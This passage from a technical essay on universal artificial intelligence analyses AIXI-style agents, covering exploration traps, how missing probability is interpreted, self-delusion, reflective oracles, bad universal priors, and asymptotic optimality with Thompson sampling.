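| 2 | 1 | 0.72 | 1.02 |
| 10 | 5 | 3.6 | 6.3 |
| 100 | 50 | 36 | 65.7 |

Without the trap, exploration is worthwhile with two or more steps remaining. Even with a prior of only 0.01 on world A, it is worthwhile with 124 or more steps remaining, and any positive prior is enough if the horizon is long enough.

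According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), AIXI automatically, or at least implicitly, solves the trade-off between exploring and exploiting known rewards. This fairly describes the version without the trap, where the formula leads the agent to explore without a separate rule for doing so. With the trap, an agent following the same formula settles the trade-off by never exploring. Leike similarly says that Bayesian agents explore when their beliefs make it worthwhile, but do not explore general classes of environments completely.

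If the agent were forced to explore by pressing right with probability 1% at each step, it would eventually discover world A, but in world B it would have a more than 99% chance of entering the trap within 500 steps. Leike also discusses knowledge-seeking agents, which ignore reward and try to gain as much information as possible. Such an agent would press right immediately, because it would expect to gain 0.97 bits of information from pressing right and none from pressing left. In world B, it would receive no reward from then on.

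Hutter gives a starker example. The first action leads either to maximum reward forever or to zero reward forever, and nothing indicates which action leads to which. No agent can do well in both versions, so he proposed a more lenient standard that counts the cycles in which the agent's action differs from what an informed agent would do after the same history. A single disastrous choice then counts as one error, and a good agent's share of errors should tend to zero. The agent in world A fails even this standard, because every press of left is an error.

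The actual AIXI considers all computable environments, so whether it behaves this way depends on its prior. For example, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes a "dogmatic prior", under which the agent strongly expects any departure from a fixed policy to bring zero reward forever.

### What a complete history leaves undetermined

Let w(ν) be the prior weight of an environment ν and h a history with actions a₁…aₜ and percepts e₁…eₜ. Bayes' rule gives the odds between two environments after h:

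w(ν₁|h) / w(ν₂|h) = w(ν₁) / w(ν₂) × ν₁(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) / ν₂(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ).

If both environments gave the same probability to every percept the agent has seen, the last fraction is 1 and the prior odds remain. This holds however long the history is and however much the two environments differ about other actions. (The rule takes the actions as given, so it does not treat the agent's own choices as evidence.)

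A complete history can leave most of an environment unobserved. A deterministic environment for three cycles of the two-button machine must specify 14 percepts, one for each of the 2 possible first actions, the 4 possible pairs of actions and the 8 possible triples. A complete history reveals only 3 of these entries. With four possible percepts there are 4¹⁴, or about 268 million, such environments, and 4¹¹, or about 4.2 million, still fit the history. After 20 cycles the history has revealed 20 of 2,097,150 entries. For a passive predictor, a deterministic sequence has only one entry per cycle, so the past reveals every entry up to the present.

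Evidence about one action can still change the forecast for another if some hypothesis connects them. Suppose there is also a world C, in which left gives a reward of 0.6 and right safely gives 0.9, and the priors for A, B and C are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. If the agent presses left and receives 0.5, this rules out C and raises the probability that right is a trap from 0.2 to 0.4. The odds between A and B are still 3:2, and only pressing right can change them.

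An agent can learn about an action it has not taken from someone else's data, if that data includes the action. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) considers an agent that must learn from a history produced by another policy. A policy is self-optimising for a class of environments if, as that history grows, its expected future reward approaches the best possible in every environment in the class. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI has this property for a class whenever some policy does.

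For worlds A and B, one recorded press of right is enough for a self-optimising policy to exist, since it shows which world produced the record. If the other policy pressed only left, no self-optimising policy exists, because both worlds produce the same record and a good policy would have to press right after it in one world and avoid right in the other. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), Hutter argued that AIXI could learn any learnable task. The trap is consistent with his claim, because no agent can learn which world it is in from presses of left alone.

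### Missing probability as death or ignorance

In world B, reward stops after one press of right, so an environment that ended at that point would give the agent the same total reward. The universal mixture contains many environments that can end, because no algorithm can identify and remove all the programs that stop printing. ξ is therefore only a semimeasure, like M, and the value of an action depends on how the agent treats the missing probability.

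*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016), by Jarryd Martin, Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter, interprets missing probability as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. It proves that, for an agent that maximises expected reward, dying is equivalent to moving permanently to a state with zero reward.

The agent's estimate of its chance of death falls as it survives. Suppose it gives equal weight to a safe environment and to one in which it dies with probability 1/2 in each cycle. Each cycle it survives doubles the odds in favour of the safe environment. After ten cycles the odds are 1,024 to 1, and the estimated chance of death in the next cycle is about 0.05%, even if the agent is in the dangerous environment and has been lucky. The three authors prove that AIXI's estimate tends to zero along its own history, whatever the true probability of death. The estimate can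 stay high for actions the agent does not take, just as the agent with two buttons never stops regarding the right one as dangerous.

In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) compare this interpretation with another. They want an agent that can pursue goals other than a sum of rewards, so they need to assign a value to histories that break off. In one of their examples, action 1 gives a reward of 1 and action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each use of action 2 has a probability of 1/2 of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. The reward in cycle t has a discount factor of 2^(−t).

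Always choosing action 1 has value 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. An agent that always chooses action 2 receives the reward in cycle t only if it survives t risks, which happens with probability 2^(−t). Its value under the death interpretation is therefore the sum of 2 × 2^(−t) × 2^(−t) over all t, which is 2/3, so action 1 is better.

This calculation counts rewards that arrive before death, but Hutter's formula for AIXI counts the total reward only if the environment continues until cycle m. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, point out that with an infinite horizon this means the agent must survive forever. Always choosing action 2 would then have zero value.

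The alternative that Wyeth and Hutter propose is to treat missing probability as total ignorance about what happens next. A semimeasure ν then stands for a whole set of probability distributions, namely all those that give every event at least the probability that ν gives it. Each distribution in the set allocates the missing probability differently. To get a single value from the set, they use the Choquet integral, a form of averaging that also works when probabilities do not add up. For a total reward f that is never negative, it is

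∫ ν(f ≥ b) db, over all b from 0 to infinity.

For an ordinary probability distribution, this equals the expected value of f. For the semimeasures used here, it equals the lowest expected value of f over the distributions in the set, so an agent that maximises it is planning for the worst case.

The only possible rewards in the example are 1 and 2, so the worst continuation after a prediction breaks off is a reward of 1 in every later cycle. With this continuation, an agent that always chooses action 2 receives 2 in cycle t with probability 2^(−t) and 1 otherwise, an average of 1 + 2^(−t). The discounted total is 1 + 1/3 = 4/3, which exceeds the value of action 1, so the agent switches to action 2.

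Subtracting 3 from every reward reveals another difference:

| Interpretation | Rewards | Always action 1 | Always action 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1 and 2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Ignorance | 1 and 2 | 1 | 4/3 |
| Death | −2 and −1 | −2 | −1/3 |
| Ignorance | −2 and −1 | −2 | −5/3 |

Under the death interpretation, the subtraction changes the preferred action from 1 to 2, because death is worth zero, which is now better than any reward. An agent whose rewards are all negative therefore has a reason to seek death. Under the ignorance interpretation, the subtraction lowers both values by 3 and does not change the preference.

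Wyeth and Hutter prove that the two interpretations give the same value whenever zero is a possible reward and no reward is negative. The worst continuation then gives zero reward forever, the same reward as death. The two interpretations are therefore equivalent for an AIXI agent whose possible rewards lie between 0 and 1 and include 0.

Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that missing probability tends to match a real chance of death. They concede that ignorance alone does not justify assuming the worst, and suggest looking for a principled way to redistribute the missing probability. Solomonoff's normalisation is one candidate. In their example, it would remove the risk and give action 2 a value of 2.

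## The agent's own actions as evidence

A prize is in one of two boxes, with equal odds. An expert with a good but imperfect tip opens the correct box with probability 0.9. Someone who watches the expert open the left box should raise the probability that the prize is there from 0.5 to

0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9.

Suppose an agent without a tip opens the left box itself. Its history contains the same entry, "left". If it treats that entry as an expert's choice, it also raises its probability for the left box to 0.9, and it would have done the same for the right box if it had opened that one. It therefore expects to win nine times out of ten whichever box it opens, but it wins only half the time.

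In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) use a version of this game in which the expert is always right to explain an error they call self-delusion. Their remedy is to treat the agent's own action as an intervention, which in the theory of causation means setting a variable from outside. In the version above, the expert opens left with probability 0.9 if the prize is there and 0.1 if it is not. An intervention replaces both numbers with one probability that is the same wherever the prize is. That probability cancels out of Bayes' rule, so the agent's belief that the prize is on the left stays at 0.5.

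To use this remedy, the agent has to know what causes what. If a host waits for the agent's choice and then puts the prize in the chosen box, the choice determines where the prize is. If the agent can see the prize before choosing, both calculations give the same answer, because the choice adds no information.

Further observations do not always correct the error. Suppose one box is permanently better and yields a coin with probability 0.6 each time, while the other yields one with probability 0.4. If the agent opens the left box and finds nothing, it should multiply the odds that left is better by 0.4/0.6, or 2/3. If it also treats its own choice as an expert's, it multiplies the odds by a further 0.9/0.1, or 9, so each failure makes them six times higher. Starting from even odds, the correct probability that left is better after ten failures is 1.7%, but the deluded agent's odds in favour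 of left are 60 million to one, so it opens left again and counts that choice as further evidence.

Ortega and colleagues raise the problem because of language models and similar systems, which learn from records of people who had information the records leave out, and then continue from text they generated themselves. AIXI avoids the error because its mixture ξ assigns no probabilities to actions.

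### Learning only from observations

Ortega (2026), in *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation*, builds a universal agent on the rule that its own actions are never evidence. Each hypothesis p is a program that generates complete histories of actions and observations. After a history h, it gives probability νₚ(a | h) to the next action a and νₚ(o | ha) to the observation o that follows. The prior weight w(p) is larger for shorter programs. After t cycles, the weights are

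w(p | a₁o₁…aₜoₜ) ∝ w(p) × νₚ(o₁ | a₁) × νₚ(o₂ | a₁o₁a₂) × … × νₚ(oₜ | a₁o₁…aₜ),

where ∝ means that the agent rescales the weights so that they add up to one. The formula leaves out the probabilities of the actions, so an action alone changes no weight. To act, the agent picks a program at random according to the current weights and does what that program would do next. The agent does not maximise reward. A reward is just one kind of observation, and pursuing it is one pattern of behaviour that the agent might learn.

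This rule prevents self-delusion, but it can leave the agent's behaviour dependent on its prior, however long its history. Two programs may predict the same observations but choose different actions. Observations cannot distinguish them, and the agent's own actions do not count as evidence, so their relative odds never change from the prior.

Ortega solves this by letting the world supply some of the actions. In an endless worksheet of sums, for example, a coin toss decides whether the world or the agent writes each answer. An answer written by the world is an observation, so it counts as evidence. When the agent writes, its target is the counterfactual action, the answer the world would have written in the same space.

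Let Dₜ be the relative entropy of the target's distribution with respect to the distribution from which the agent draws its t-th answer. Ortega proves that

Σ E[Dₜ] ≤ r × ln(1/w(μ)), summed over all the agent's answers.

Here μ is the program that generates the world, ρ is the probability that the coin toss assigns a given space to the agent, and r is an upper bound on ρ/(1 − ρ) across all spaces.

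The proof has two steps. First, by dominance, the mixture's log loss on everything the world writes exceeds μ's by at most ln(1/w(μ)) nats. The printed answers are part of that text, and no part of the expected excess is negative, so the expected excess on the printed answers is also at most ln(1/w(μ)). The second step uses the coin toss. The agent's forecast for an answer is the same whoever turns out to write it, so a space with expected divergence Δ contributes ρΔ to the total for the agent's answers and (1 − ρ)Δ to the total for the printed ones. The agent's total is therefore at most r times the printed total.

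If μ is a 100-bit program with weight 2^(−100), ln(1/w(μ)) is about 69.3. With a fair coin, r = 1 and the total divergence is at most 69.3. If every sum has one fixed answer, the expected number of wrong answers has the same limit. This is because an agent that assigns probability p to the right answer errs with probability 1 − p, which is never more than −ln p. If the world prints only one answer in ten, r = 9 and the limit rises to about 624.

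The bound depends on several conditions:

- The coin's bias may depend on the visible history, but the toss must not otherwise depend on the answer the world would write. A textbook that prints only the easy answers breaks this condition.
- The history must not reveal in advance who will write. If a mark identified the agent's spaces, a program that gave correct answers in unmarked spaces and wrote 0 in marked ones would predict every observation perfectly.
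- The world must be a single program in the agent's class that never stops. It must also respond to an action in the same way whoever wrote it.

The box game with a hidden prize violates the last condition. A prize follows the expert's choice 90% of the time but the agent's choice only half the time. Ortega's bound therefore applies to demonstrations in which the relevant information is visible, but not to those by experts with private knowledge.

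Ortega states that the result guarantees neither high reward nor safety. The agent's target is whatever the world would have produced, so an agent that learns from a careless student's worksheet learns to make careless mistakes.

### Predicting actions together with percepts

The alternative is to apply Solomonoff's M to the whole history, including the actions. The probability of a percept e after history h and action a is then M(hae)/M(ha). Each action shifts weight towards the hypotheses that gave it a higher probability. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) call an agent that plans with these predictions "joint AIXI". They note that researchers had usually assumed, without proof, that it would fail.

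The main negative result uses a very simple environment, in which each percept is a copy of the latest action, 0 or 1. By dominance, the probability that ξ assigns to the correct percepts never falls below a fixed positive level, whatever the actions. But for some sequence of actions, the joint predictor's probability for the correct percepts tends to zero, and it infinitely often assigns the next percept a probability well short of 1. The joint predictor therefore lacks the dominance that guarantees ξ's success.

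Wyeth and Hutter prove that normalising M, so that its probabilities for the next symbol add up to one, makes the joint predictor learn every deterministic computable environment. Its probability for the correct percept tends to 1 whatever the actions, as long as the percepts never stop. So on the troublesome sequence, M without normalisation keeps leaving some probability unassigned rather than shifting it to the wrong percept. An agent may interpret this unassigned probability as a chance of dying.

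These results concern the worst case. The actions in the negative result form an uncomputable sequence, and Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether joint AIXI would ever choose such a sequence. They also leave open whether the normalised version can learn environments with random percepts. Their positive result does not bound the total error, whereas Hutter's result for ξ does.

Wyeth and Hutter also describe a mixture that combines the two approaches. It includes every hypothesis about complete histories but, like Ortega's rule, updates the weights using only the percepts. Because M is one of these hypotheses, the combined mixture's total log loss on the percepts exceeds the joint predictor's by at most a constant, for every sequence of actions. The same is true relative to ξ. An agent that does not count its own actions as evidence can therefore predict its percepts almost as well as one that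 does.

### When similar agents meet

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* defends joint prediction for agents that meet others like themselves. Each hypothesis is a "universe" λ that generates both the agent's actions and its percepts. The agent multiplies the weight of λ by λ(a | h) after each action and by λ(e | ha) after each percept, then rescales the weights. The agent's own actions can therefore be evidence about other agents in the same universe.

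The main example is the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, in which an agent plays a single game against an exact copy of itself. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. To make the example more general, let s be the probability that the other player is a copy and will make the same choice. If it is not a copy, it cooperates with probability 1/2. An agent that treats its own choice as evidence expects the following:

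| Probability of a copy, s | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 2 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 |

An agent that treats its own action as evidence about the other player cooperates if s is above 3/7. An agent that treats its action as an intervention assumes the other player cooperates with probability 1/2, whatever it does itself. It expects 1.5 from cooperating and 3 from defecting, so it defects for every value of s. When two copies of the same agent play each other and know they are copies, agents of the first kind cooperate and get 3 each, while agents of the second kind defect and get 1 each.

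Philosophers have long disagreed about which agent is rational. Evidential decision theory recommends the action that an agent would be most pleased to learn it had taken, which here is cooperation. Causal decision theory recommends the action with the best consequences. Its supporters argue for defecting because neither player's choice affects the other's, and defecting earns more whatever the other player does (5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, 1 instead of 0 if the other defects).

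*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* also argues that a preference for short programs leads to evidence of this kind. If an agent's program takes 1,000 bits, describing a universe with two copies of it takes about 1,000 bits plus a short instruction to run the program twice. Describing two unrelated agents of the same size takes about 2,000 bits. The universal prior therefore favours universes with similar agents, and it always makes the agent's policy somewhat informative about its environment.

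With a different prior, an agent can predict its own actions without learning anything about the world from them. Suppose it treats its policy π and the environment ν as independent, with prior weight w(π)w(ν) for each pair. Updating on a history multiplies this weight by π's probabilities for the actions and by ν's probabilities for the percepts. The result is still a product of one factor for π and one for ν, so the actions change only the agent's beliefs about its policy. Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, works this way.

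Whether an agent's actions are evidence about the world depends on whether its prior connects the two. In the twin game, the two choices are connected because the same program makes both. In the box game, a tip connects the expert's choice to the location, but the agent has no tip. The deluded agent's mistake is a false hypothesis about what produces its own actions.

A true hypothesis can correct this mistake. Suppose the deluded agent starts with a probability of 99% for "an expert chooses, and left is better" and 1% for "the agent always opens left, and right is better". The expert hypothesis gives each failure on the left a probability of 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, counting the choice as well as the result. The true hypothesis gives it 1 × 0.6 = 0.6. After ten failures the odds are about 1.7 to 1 in favour of the truth, and after twenty they are about 276 to 1. The hypothesis "the agent chooses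 at random, and right is better" describes the boxes correctly but not the agent. It gives each failure a probability of only 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so each failure makes it less likely relative to the expert hypothesis.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves a general theorem that if an agent's mixture dominates the true universe, including the agent itself, then its forecasts of its own actions and percepts converge to the true probabilities with probability one. A group of such agents approaches a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is approximately the best one given its own beliefs. In the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents can cooperate in such an equilibrium. But the theorem covers only the histories that occur, so an agent that always cooperates may go on believing that its partner would match a defection, whether or not that is true.

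### Worlds that contain the agent

All these convergence theorems require the mixture to give the true process positive weight, or at least to dominate it. Statisticians call a problem realisable when it meets this requirement. In game theory, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer called a similar condition a "grain of truth" in 1993. AIXI's mixture meets the theorems' requirement in every computable environment. But AIXI's own policy is not computable, and Leike proved that it is not even limit computable. A world containing a second AIXI therefore lies outside the class covered by AIXI's mixture, so the theorems don't guarantee that AIXI will learn to predict it. Joint AIXI has the same problem with any universe that contains joint AIXI.

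Adding the missing policy to the class does not solve the problem. Suppose agent 1 adds agent 2's policy to its hypotheses. This changes agent 1's predictions and may change its best policy. Agent 2 must then add this new policy to its hypotheses, which may change its best policy, and so on. To avoid this loop, the class must already contain the best policies for agents whose hypotheses are the policies in that class.

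A small class of strategies can contain a best response to every prior over it. Suppose two players repeat the Prisoner's Dilemma forever, with each round worth 0.9 times the one before. Each player assumes that the other either always defects, or cooperates until somebody defects and then defects forever. If a player gives probability p to the second strategy, starting with cooperation is worth 9 + 21p and starting with defection is worth 10 + 4p, so the player should cooperate first if p is above 1/17. After the first round, the player knows which strategy the opponent is using, and the player's best continuation matches one of the two strategies.

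Large classes are much harder. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) reports that progress after 1993 was slow and that several researchers proved impossibility results. The solution came in 2015, when Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced reflective oracles. An oracle is a hypothetical device that answers questions a program cannot settle by itself. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "does program T output 1 with probability greater than q?", where T may consult the same oracle.

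A reflective oracle can answer a machine's queries about that machine's own output without contradiction, because it may answer at random when the true probability is exactly the query's threshold q. Suppose T queries the oracle about whether T will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Either definite answer would be false. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, T outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, so a random answer is allowed. Randomising also works for a game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Each player wants to do the opposite of what the other predicts, and in the only equilibrium both choose at random.

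In 2016 Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein used reflective oracles to build a large class with a grain of truth. The class consists of the policies that a program can carry out with access to such an oracle. These include every computable policy and policies that are best for agents with beliefs over the class itself. They proved that some reflective oracle is limit computable, so an ordinary computer can approach its answers.

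Agents that use Thompson sampling draw one hypothesis from their current beliefs, follow the best policy for it for a while, and then draw again. When several such agents interact in any unknown computable environment, their play converges to an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can gain more than a small amount ε by changing only its own policy.

Wyeth and colleagues, including Leike and Taylor, report that the 2016 paper did not fully solve Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. The paper concentrated on Thompson sampling, whereas the problem concerns agents that always follow the best policy given their beliefs. They prove that such Bayesian agents converge to an ε-Nash equilibrium if they know the game and repeat it forever. For unknown games, they still rely on Thompson sampling. The strategies in both results are limit computable. The same methods also provide consistent beliefs for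 a self-predicting agent like Self-AIXI, whose designers had not shown that its actual policy was among its hypotheses.

The class of a version of AIXI with a reflective oracle therefore includes its own policy and those of others like it. Wyeth and Hutter think this neatly resolves the problems they found in joint AIXI, but they call its need for unlimited computation a serious limitation. The agents must also share an oracle, because two reflective oracles can give different answers about the same program. For example, a program might query the oracle about whether it will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then output 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. Both answers are consistent, so agents that use different oracles can make opposite predictions about this program.

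## The choice of reference machine and what "optimal" can mean

For a passive predictor, the choice of reference machine hardly matters in the long run. The invariance theorem implies that switching machines raises the bound on wrong guesses for a deterministic sequence by at most a constant. If the constant is 1,000, then over a billion symbols the bound rises by at most one error per million symbols.

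Short sequences have no such guarantee. If the shortest program for a sequence on a machine is longer than m bits, the theory cannot guarantee fewer than m errors. Sterkenburg adds that, depending on the machines, the probabilities two universal priors assign to any single sequence can differ by any ratio. For every pair of universal predictors, there is also a sequence on which their forecasts never converge. No program can generate such a sequence, because on a computable sequence both predictors converge to the correct symbols.

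A poor choice of reference machine can do permanent damage to an agent, because the agent's prior influences which actions it takes and therefore which data it sees. A predictor's data, by contrast, eventually outweigh any bias in its prior. Leike concludes that AIXI can have no counterpart of the invariance theorem. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, by Leike and Hutter, supports this with universal reference machines that make AIXI behave badly.

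### Indifference and dogma

Their simpler construction is for an agent with a lifetime of m cycles and two actions, 0 and 1. The new machine reads m random bits before the rest of its program. In each cycle it swaps the agent's action if that cycle's bit is 1, then passes the result to the original machine. The original machine therefore receives 0 or 1 with equal probability whatever the agent does, so the mixture's forecasts do not depend on the actions. Even if action 0 has been rewarded 50 times out of 50 and action 1 never has, the agent expects the same reward from both in the next cycle, because that cycle has its own random bit. Every policy is then optimal according to this "indifference prior". The construction works only for a fixed lifetime, because the machine stops scrambling actions after cycle m.

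The "dogmatic prior" also works for agents that live forever. It makes AIXI follow a chosen policy π by assigning high probability to a permanent penalty for deviating from it. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the value of a policy is its expected discounted future reward, rescaled to the same range. The construction starts from any computable deterministic policy π, an ordinary universal mixture ξ and a small number ε.

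1. Define an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent does what π would do. After the first departure from π, it gives zero reward forever. A program can approximate ν from below, because it can do so for ξ and can compute π. The environment ν therefore belongs to AIXI's class.
2. Form the new mixture ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ. It contains ξ with a positive weight, so it still dominates every environment in the class and is still universal.
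3. Let the agent follow π for any number of cycles. Both ν and ξ give the same probabilities to everything it sees, so the odds between them stay at 1 to ε. The agent's belief in ν remains 1/(1 + ε).
4. Compare the next actions. If the agent keeps following π, the value it expects is V, the value of π under ξ after the history so far. If it departs from π, it expects nothing from ν and at most 1 from ξ, which gives at most ε/(1 + ε).

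The second value is less than ε, so the action that π recommends is the only optimal one whenever V is greater than ε. The agent therefore has a reason to deviate from π only if it expects almost no reward from following it. Both the paper and Leike's thesis use the condition that V is greater than ε, where V is the agent's own estimate of π's value, not the true value.

Suppose the two-button machine drops a coin with probability 3/4 when the agent presses L and 1/4 when it presses R, π is "always press R", and ε is 0.01. The agent is 99% sure that pressing L would end all reward, so it expects at most 0.0099 from pressing L. After many presses of R, it expects about 0.25 from continuing. As long as its estimate for R stays above 0.01, it never presses L. After 1,000 cycles it has about 250 coins instead of the 750 it could have expected from pressing L, even though its forecasts for R are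 accurate.

With a dogmatic prior, AIXI can do worse than chance even at predicting a sequence. Suppose the agent earns 1 for each correct bit and 0 for each wrong one, and the policy π gets only every third bit right. A prior that is dogmatic about π keeps AIXI to an average reward of 1/3, while random guessing earns 1/2. An agent with a horizon of one cycle avoids this problem because it ignores later rewards, including any it expects to lose by deviating from π.

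Leike and Hutter call such machines unnatural, but nobody has found a definition of "natural" that picks out the good ones. One proposal is to require short interpreters between the new machine and a standard one, but the dogmatic machine can meet this requirement. For ε = 0.01, it needs an interpreter of only 7 bits to run ordinary programs. The interpreter in the other direction has to describe π, ε and the standard machine, but it can also be short. A passive predictor would make at most 7 more wrong guesses because of those 7 bits. Requiring short interpreters also leaves open which machine is the standard one. Markus Müller tried to avoid that question in 2010 by weighting each machine according to how easily the others simulate it. Leike reports that the stationary distribution this method needs does not exist.

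### Standards that AIXI meets

A good standard of optimality should exclude bad policies and should not depend on an arbitrary choice of machine. It should not require the maximum reward in every cycle, because in some environments no action earns it. It also should not require a learner to act as well from the start as an agent that knows the true environment, because the learner has to find out which environment it is in.

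A policy is *Bayes-optimal* for a mixture ξ if no other policy has a higher value under ξ after any history. AIXI is Bayes-optimal by definition, but the dogmatic agent is also Bayes-optimal for its own mixture. If the lifetime is finite, every deterministic policy is the only Bayes-optimal policy for some universal mixture, at least on the histories it can produce.

Shane Legg and Hutter proposed a measure of intelligence in 2007, based on the idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The score of a policy π is its value at the start of its life in each environment, averaged with the prior weights:

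Υ(π) = Σ w(ν) V(π, ν), summed over all environments ν in the class.

This sum equals the value of π in the mixture ξ, so AIXI gets the highest possible score if it and the measure use the same mixture. No policy scores exactly 0 or 1, because the class contains one environment that always gives a reward of 1 and another that always gives 0.

A different reference machine can reverse the ranking. Suppose AIXI's first action is L, and an environment gives zero reward forever after an initial L but a reward of 1 forever after any other first action. A mixture that gives this environment a weight of 0.99 and ξ a weight of 0.01 is still universal. Under this mixture, AIXI scores at most 0.01, and every policy that starts with another action scores at least 0.99. Leike and Hutter also prove that any computable policy, including one that does nothing, can be made to score as close to the maximum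 as desired by choosing a suitable universal mixture.

A high score does not require learning either. With a discount factor of 0.99 per cycle, a policy that copies AIXI's actions from a table for the first 459 cycles and then does nothing scores within 0.01 of AIXI. The table would be too large to build, since it would have an entry for every possible history over those cycles, but it is finite, so the policy is computable.

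A policy is *Pareto-optimal* if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This definition does not use weights. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto-optimal. Leike and Hutter later showed that every policy is Pareto-optimal in the class of all computable environments.

Every policy is Pareto-optimal, including "always press R". Suppose instead that some policy σ is at least as good as a policy π in every environment and better in at least one. The two must then choose differently after some history that both can reach. Now take an environment that produces the percepts of that history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent chooses π's action and 0 forever otherwise. σ does worse than π in this environment, which contradicts the assumption. The environment is computable even if π is not, because its program needs to contain only one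 finite history and one action.

### Learning to act optimally

*Asymptotic optimality* allows an agent time to learn. At each point in the agent's history, the gap is the difference between the best value anyone could achieve from there in the true environment and the value of the agent's own policy. An asymptotically optimal agent's gap tends to zero in every environment in the class, in one of several senses:

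| Type | What tends to zero | Results for computable environments |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | The gap itself, with probability one | No deterministic policy achieves it |
| In mean | The expected gap | Thompson sampling achieves it |
| Weak | The average gap over the agent's life so far, with probability one | BayesExp achieves it if the horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age |

According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, researchers had conjectured that AIXI was strongly asymptotically optimal. Laurent Orseau showed in 2010 and 2013 that it is not even weakly asymptotically optimal. His result does not depend on a bad prior, and it holds for every agent that maximises expected reward under a mixture over all computable environments.

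Leike's version of the proof uses an environment μ in which action β always pays 1/2. Action α starts a detour with no reward, and a detour that starts in cycle t is long enough to use up all but a fraction 1/t of the remaining discount weight. If the agent took such detours infinitely often, its true value at the start of each detour would tend to zero. Its own estimate would too, since agents learn the value of the policy they follow. But μ is deterministic and gives probability 1 to everything the agent observes, so its weight in the mixture never falls below its initial weight w. Always taking β therefore has an estimated value of at least w/2, and the agent's estimate for its own policy can't be lower. This contradicts the estimate tending to zero, so the agent takes α only finitely often.

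Another computable environment matches μ until after the agent's last detour and from then on gives reward 1 for every α. The agent has the same history there, so it never tries α again and has a gap of 1/2 forever. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect", because the agent eventually decides that its current strategy is good enough that further exploration isn't worthwhile.

In 2011 Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter proved that no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, which would require the gap between its value and the optimal value to shrink to zero in each one. *A Model-Free Universal AI* reports that their result also rules out the weaker goal of eventually keeping the gap below a fixed ε, for every ε less than 1/4. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* listed strong asymptotic optimality as impossible, but Leike stresses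 in his later thesis that the theorem applies only to deterministic policies.

To be asymptotically optimal, an agent must explore infinitely often, because the environment might improve after the agent stops exploring. Each exploration must last a whole effective horizon, which is the number of cycles that carry nearly all of the remaining discount weight, because a reward may lie at the end of a path that long and an agent that turns back halfway would not find it. If the horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age, each full exploration takes up a fixed share of its lifetime so far, and no deterministic policy achieves even weak asymptotic optimality.

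### Adding exploration

BayesExp, which Lattimore introduced in 2013, normally acts like AIXI but explores for a whole effective horizon when it expects to gain enough information. Thompson sampling has no separate exploration phase. The agent repeatedly draws a hypothesis and acts on it, and in Leike's version it follows each one for one effective horizon.

Thompson sampling overcomes the dogmatic prior. Suppose the agent on the two-button machine has only two hypotheses. The true one has probability 1/101, and the one in which pressing L ends all reward has probability 100/101. AIXI would press R forever. A Thompson sampler draws the true hypothesis once in 101 draws on average, and when it does, it presses L for a whole horizon. The first coin that drops after that refutes the false hypothesis, and from then on the agent always presses L.

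Leike's informal argument for the general case divides the environments the agent might draw into three groups:

- Some have a best policy that also works well in the true environment, so the agent does well by following it.
- Some promise more reward than the true environment can deliver. The agent learns from the disappointment.
- Some promise too little, and their best policies may never reveal the mistake. But draws from the first group do, because they bring more reward than these environments predict.

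The true environment is in the first group and keeps a positive probability, so such draws never stop. Leike and his co-authors published the full proof in 2016. It shows that, with any discounting, Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean for every countable class of environments that contains the true one.

Thompson sampling is not strongly asymptotically optimal. An agent that has drawn a false hypothesis keeps acting on it until the next draw, even after it could have seen that turning back was better. In one of Leike's examples, the agent's value falls short of the optimum by (γ − γ²)/2 infinitely often, where γ is the discount factor per cycle. This shortfall is 0.125 for γ = 0.5 and about 0.005 for γ = 0.99.

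Thompson sampling can also explore when the expected gain is too small to justify it. Suppose an agent faces 101 levers. The first always pays 0.99. Of the other 100, one pays 1 and the rest pay nothing, and each is equally likely to be the one that pays. Over 100 pulls, an agent that maximises expected reward stays with the first lever and loses 1 compared with someone who knows the best lever. A Thompson sampler that resamples after every pull always tries a lever it believes might pay 1, and loses about 50 on average before it finds the right one.

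In AIQI, Yegon Kim and Juho Lee take a different approach. Most universal agents predict percepts and then plan. AIQI predicts its own future reward directly, which makes it "model-free". Before each action it does the following:

1. For each possible action, it forecasts the discounted reward it will collect over the next H cycles, rounded down to one of M levels. The forecast comes from a universal mixture of reward-predicting hypotheses.
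2. It takes the action with the highest expected total, except that with a small probability τ it picks an action at random.

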